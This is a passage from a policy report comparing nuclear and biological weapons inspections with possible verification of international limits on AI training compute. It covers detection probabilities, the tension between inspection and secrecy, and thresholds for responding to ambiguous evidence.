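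The agency therefore used a second method to work out how much the plant could have produced. Inspectors went through many thousands of pages of records on the plant's operation, its shutdowns and the chemical losses peculiar to its design. Safeguards agreements required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. They included equipment logs and, from 1980, electricity consumption, and showed, for example, that technical problems had stopped enrichment between August 1979 and July 1981.

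By September 1993 inspectors had clarified enough of the history to shrink the gap substantially. *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) called it "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium balance was consistent and that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced matched the declared amount.

An IAEA team, with outside nuclear weapons experts, interviewed the people who had run South Africa's weapons programme and compared the arms maker's records of uranium received and returned with the Atomic Energy Corporation's. It also matched identification numbers on surviving parts against log books that recorded how engineers had built each finished weapon. The team visited every site it asked to see, including some that South Africa had not listed. In July 1993, IAEA inspectors watched workers fill the Vastrap shafts with sand and concrete. South Africa gave the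 agency a standing invitation to return.

The agency could not resolve everything. A larger enrichment plant, which made reactor fuel, still had an unexplained gap in its uranium-235 balance in September 1993. Neither the Atomic Energy Corporation nor the arms maker had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme. South Africa had kept no record of dismantling its first device, and it would not name the foreign suppliers of some of its imported uranium. The agency concluded that it had no information suggesting undeclared sites, which is weaker than saying there were none.

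De Klerk's disclosure of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme did not cover its chemical and biological one. The military had run that programme in secret in the 1980s, although the country had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. Much of what the public knows about it came from hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998.

### What separated the cases

| | Israel | Soviet Union | Iraq | South Africa |
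|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Dimona was peaceful | It was complying with the biological weapons ban | No biological weapons (1991); no banned weapons left (2002) | Complete nuclear inventory (1991); six devices built and dismantled (1993) |
| Access | Short tours as guests | None until 1991, then non-military sites | Any site, but no inspectors from 1998 to 2002 | Every site the IAEA asked for |
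| Records | Refused | KGB took hospital files; doctors kept samples | Many destroyed, some faked | Production records from the mid-1970s; most weapons documents destroyed |
| Insiders | Vanunu, 1986 | Pasechnik, 1989 | Kamel, 1995; captured officials after 2003 | Programme staff, with official permission |
| Time to an answer | 25 years from the first visit | 17 years from the treaty taking effect | About 4 years for the false denial, under 2 for the true one | Less than 6 months from disclosure, with some gaps |

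South Africa and Iraq both secretly destroyed weapons before inspectors could count them, and both also destroyed documents. The IAEA could largely confirm South Africa's account within months, but Iraq's remained in doubt for more than a decade.

Inspectors could check South Africa's account more fully than Iraq's, in large part because South Africa had kept the logs of the plant that enriched its uranium. Although it had shredded its bomb designs, the logs let inspectors put a limit on how many bombs it might have built. Iraq had no comparable records for its biological agents. Its claims were also harder to prove because a small sample of anthrax can be grown into a large stock, whereas making more highly enriched uranium requires an enrichment plant. Iraq had also lied for four years to the same inspectors it later needed to convince.

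The most useful South African records were those that engineers and accountants had made for their own purposes, years before anyone planned an inspection. An AI developer's job logs and electricity bills could be useful in the same way, if the company keeps them long enough. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, so South Africa could have thrown away most of the records that supported its account.

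Access to sites mattered less than it appears to. UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq, but it learned of the growth media through suppliers' records. At Dimona, access without records or measurements did harm, because each reassuring visit gave Washington a reason to worry less. The visitors saw only what Eshkol had agreed to show them. OpenAI's assessors are similarly limited, but they can say publicly when a restriction affected their findings.

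A state's willingness to let inspectors in is also ambiguous evidence. Israeli hosts were friendly to inspectors despite having something to hide, while Iraq, which had little to hide, cooperated in 2002 under threat of invasion. South Africa's openness was stronger evidence because the IAEA chose many of the sites and could check interviews against old records that would have been very hard to forge consistently.

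### The programmes that nobody found

In early 1986, before Vanunu spoke, all four of these states had secret weapons programmes that a historian could not have confirmed from public evidence. Any list of known cases leaves out every programme that is still secret.

Omitting undiscovered programmes makes detection look better than it is. Three of the four cases include a defector or a whistleblower, but this does not show that insiders usually come forward, because a programme whose staff all stayed silent is less likely to be on the list. The times in the table have the same flaw, since a programme still hidden after 50 years has no discovery date to include.

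The record lacks most truthful assurances as well as successful deceptions. Many governments have truthfully said that they have no secret weapons programme, but few of them attracted inspectors with a special mandate or left files that historians wanted to read. The best-documented cases therefore come mostly from states that had lied at some point. The four cases here also can't show how often assurances are false, because they were chosen for their different outcomes.

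## How much trust a clean report justifies

Anyone reading an inspection report has to decide how far to believe it, even without knowing how often official assurances are false. If inspectors find nothing wrong, there may have been nothing to find, or they may have missed something. Which is more likely depends on how good the inspectors are and how much reason the reader had to be suspicious beforehand.

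### What one check can tell you

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 developers all say they have no hidden training programme, and 100 of them are lying. A government checks them with a method that catches 70% of hidden programmes and wrongly flags 5% of honest developers. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI.

| | Alarm | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
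| Hidden programme | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| No hidden programme | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 developers with clean reports, 30 have a hidden programme, so a clean report lowers the chance that a developer has one from 10% to about 3.4%. An alarm raises it to about 61%, because 70 of the 115 alarms are real.

The same check gives very different answers if the government starts with a different level of suspicion.

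| Chance of a hidden programme before the check | After a clean report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |

Two officials can therefore read the same report and reasonably disagree. They may also disagree about how good the check is. An official who thinks it catches only 20% of hidden programmes would lower the estimated chance of one only slightly after a clean report, from 10% to 8.6%. American analysts took a similar view of inspections in Iraq in 2002.

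False alarms add up when a government checks many developers or checks them often. With 30 honest developers and a 5% error rate, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a single round. If the government checked every month and the errors were unrelated, each honest developer would have a 46% chance of a false alarm within a year.

Following a cheap check with a more reliable one can limit the damage from errors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares this to pooled medical testing, in which a laboratory screens many people cheaply and then tests a few of them carefully. Suppose a follow-up inspection catches 90% of hidden programmes and wrongly flags 1% of honest developers. It would confirm 63 of the 70 real alarms and clear nearly all of the 45 honest developers. But it would also clear seven developers with hidden programmes,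 so the chance that a cleared developer was hiding something would still be 14%, slightly higher than before the first check.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

If there are no false alarms, 30 of the 930 developers that pass the first check have hidden programmes, or about 3.2%. If a second check also catches 70% of hidden programmes, and its failures are independent of the first one's, nine of the 909 developers that pass both checks still have hidden programmes, or about 1%.

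If both checks examine only the computers that developers declare, the second may miss the same 30 programmes as the first. The chance then stays at 3.2%, however many times the government repeats the checks. Most real pairs of checks would fall somewhere in between. A second check that caught only a fifth of the programmes the first had missed would lower the chance to 2.6%.

For the most sensitive nuclear materials, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a state that diverts them from a declared site. But for decades, its standard agreements gave it little power to look for undeclared sites. According to Baker, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under those agreements, and the inspections didn't reveal them. Some of Iraq's secret work took place in buildings next to declared ones.

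A high detection rate can be misleading if the check covers only declared sites. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a developer is cheating, made up of a 3% chance at a declared site and a 7% chance at an undeclared one. If a check catches 95% of cheating at declared sites and none elsewhere, a clean report would lower the total only to 7.4%.

After the discoveries in Iraq, many states accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and follow up on tips about secret sites. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, but very few states are known to have tested it by trying to cheat. A system that caught three out of three attempts might still be no better than a coin toss, which would catch all three one time in eight.

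The IAEA can also decline to give a clean report. For 2021, it said its evaluations of possible undeclared activity were continuing for 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement. An AI inspectorate could likewise report that it had verified the declared computers but reached no conclusion about any others.

The best second check is one that would work where the first could fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four kinds of check. Three of them (audits, software records and hardware controls) usually start from computers that inspectors know about. The fourth, whistleblower protection, could prompt someone to report a computer that nobody declared.

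The IAEA compares three streams of information: what states report, what its inspectors collect, and what it learns from other sources, such as news articles and other governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail. A public database of open-source information about AI seemed the most feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers ranked second, and an itemised list of the hardware in each data centre ranked third, because it would require an authority with the power to demand it.

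Much of what the public knows about developers' computers comes from the developers themselves, and articles that repeat a company's announcement don't corroborate it. The easiest of the three tools may therefore provide the least independent evidence.

### Why states refuse stronger checks

A government that wants more certainty can ask for more access, but access exposes secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

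In their model, one state might secretly arm and another tries to detect it. Inspections must catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement. If deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance reveals too much, no level of inspection will satisfy both states.

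The detection rate needed depends on how quickly a cheater could succeed. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

(*a* + *d* × (1 − *a*)) × *R* ≥ *a* × *G* − *k*

Here *a* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, and *d* is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for complying, which the cheater loses if it is caught or if its success becomes obvious. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. With the invented values *R* = 1.5, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.1, a 20% chance of success requires a 50% chance of detection, and a 25% chance of success requires a 69% chance of detection.

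The model allows for missed cheating but not for false alarms, so it leaves out the harm of accusing a state that has complied. It is still useful for explaining why states refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them because it could not otherwise be sure about Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could track through espionage.

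Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, sees a deeper obstacle in China's and Russia's desire to overturn the existing order, which the United States wants to preserve. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of argument that hostile aims need not prevent an agreement if each side can quickly detect cheating and respond. But hostility can also end the monitoring. In 2023, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*).

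### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Besides the facts an inspector needs, AI data centres hold secrets such as model weights, training methods, customers' data and perhaps military work. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the trade-off between inspection and secrecy could disappear if a check revealed only whether the developer had complied.

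One proposal is to install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Computers there would compare confidential records with the agreed rules and release only the result. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests a similar approach to testing models, in which a protected part of a processor runs only code that both sides have approved. The inspector would also need proof that the model being tested was the one the developer had trained or was using.

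Nuclear inspections have used a low-tech version of this idea. Under New START, Russia and the United States put soft covers over the warheads on their missiles so that inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design.

Most of the equipment needed to verify AI computing does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding standards for confirming that a data centre is running only existing models. One option is to account for more than 95% of its computation, and another is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the standards.

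Even a working system would cover only declared chips, and it would expose some secrets, such as where armed forces keep their chips. A bare "no" from the system would also be hard to act on, because the inspector might not know what had gone wrong or be able to convince other governments.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify limits on large-scale AI training. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing affordable checks that protect secrets and starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, though he writes that the views are not necessarily the company's.

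Chips and *fissile material*, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb, are both physical goods that inspectors can count. Chips are easier to count in some ways, because a few firms control their supply and inspectors don't have to estimate how much is in a tank of waste, as they do with fissile material. But making weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges releases distinctive particles that inspectors can collect on swabs, whereas AI training leaves no obvious equivalent.

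A developer can also break the rules without moving any chips. If all of a state's declared uranium is still in storage, none of it is in a bomb, but chips that are all still in their racks could have been used for a forbidden training run for the past month and gone back to serving customers that morning. Baker finds no precedent in nuclear inspection for checking what a computer has been used for.

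Governments have also lost track of many chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Even the low figure is nearly three times the 100,000 chips that could pass California's 10^26 FLOP threshold in a month, although the smuggled chips are unlikely to all be in one place.

Software is much harder to contain than uranium. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors can watch workers destroy a missile, but they cannot confirm that a developer deleted every copy of a model. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend focusing controls more on how developers create models than on how people use them later. Chip limits would still help after a leak, since running many copies of a large model takes a lot of chips.

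AI training also differs from nuclear diversion in speed. The IAEA inspects sensitive sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, aiming to detect a diversion before a state could finish a weapon. A training run that passes 10^26 FLOP in a month could be over before the next monthly visit, and the developer could already have copied the model. Reliable logs would reveal the run afterwards, but preventing it would take continuous monitoring.

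Private companies are easier to inspect than states in one respect, because a government can search their offices and compel their staff to testify. There are also few large owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Nuclear inspectors already visit privately owned power plants, so inspecting companies would not be new. However, a government that wanted to break an international agreement could do so through a company, and would then have no reason to search that company properly.

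*Commercial use* weakens the comparison further. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that agreements need more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Agreements also become harder when a technology is part of the wider economy, because inspections reveal more information unrelated to weapons. Biotechnology has both problems, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. War on the Rocks says that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases". It is hard to tell what a large cluster is being used for, even though the cluster itself is easy to see.

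Cost is unlikely to rule out inspection. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million, which would cover roughly three days of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Interrupting a developer's work could cost far more than paying the inspectors.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat, while no comparable method can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. This objection is strong against an agreement that bans "dangerous" models, but weaker against a limit on training compute, which inspectors can measure. However, a compute limit will become a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, but no fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a particular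 level of danger in that way.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* presents the problem as mostly political. It argues that on-site inspectors could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run, and compares this to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The argument applies only to data centres that have inspectors, and a developer with something to hide would look for one without them.

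### Acting when the evidence stays ambiguous

According to Baker, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that the state has complied, even without proof that the state is building a weapon. In practice it first asks for an explanation, repeats its measurements or requests extra access, and it usually saves formal reports for cases with clear evidence of a serious breach. Other governments then decide how to respond.

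An AI regulator could follow the same steps, with a higher level of suspicion required for each more damaging response. If *p* is the chance of a hidden programme, a response is worthwhile when:

*p* × harm prevented if the programme exists > (1 − *p*) × cost if it does not

The response is therefore worthwhile when *p* exceeds cost / (cost + harm prevented). The values in this table are invented.

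| Response | Harm prevented if the programme exists | Cost if it does not | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more records | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Inspect at short notice | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Halt the suspected cluster for a month | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| Abandon the agreement | 100 | 300 | 75% |

With these values, if a clean report left a 3.4% chance, the regulator would need to do nothing more until the next routine check. An alarm that raised the chance to 61% would justify an inspection and a temporary halt, but not abandoning the agreement. If the inspection found nothing, the chance would fall to 14%, and the regulator should lift the halt but keep investigating.

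Officials will disagree about where to set the thresholds. It is better to have that argument before an alarm, because a government that sets them afterwards can choose thresholds that justify what it already wanted to do.

Refusing access should count against a developer, but how much depends on what the inspectors asked for. Suppose 80% of developers with hidden programmes would refuse an intrusive inspection, and 40% of honest developers would also refuse, to protect their secrets. A refusal would then raise the chance of a hidden programme from 10% to only 18%. If a less intrusive, confidential check cut refusals among honest developers to 5%, while 80% of those with hidden programmes still refused, a refusal would raise that chance from 10% to 64%. Offering the less intrusive check first therefore makes a refusal much more informative.

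Both kinds of error can be very harmful. If a government misses a hidden programme, a dangerous model may escape the agreed safeguards, and developers that held back will have fallen behind one that cheated. They may stop complying too. If the government acts on a false alarm, it can seriously damage an honest company. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, halting all its computing for 30 days would waste about $1.5 billion. After repeated false alarms, officials would also start to ignore real ones. Between states, a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, or contribute to a war, as one did in Iraq.

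Governments can reduce the harm from undetected cheating by setting limits with some margin. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement allowing a state 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. For AI, if inspectors could reliably find only clusters above 10,000 chips, a government could set the training limit low enough that a hidden cluster of 10,000 would give a cheater little advantage. As better algorithms allowed the same chips to produce more capable models, the government would have to find smaller clusters or accept more risk.
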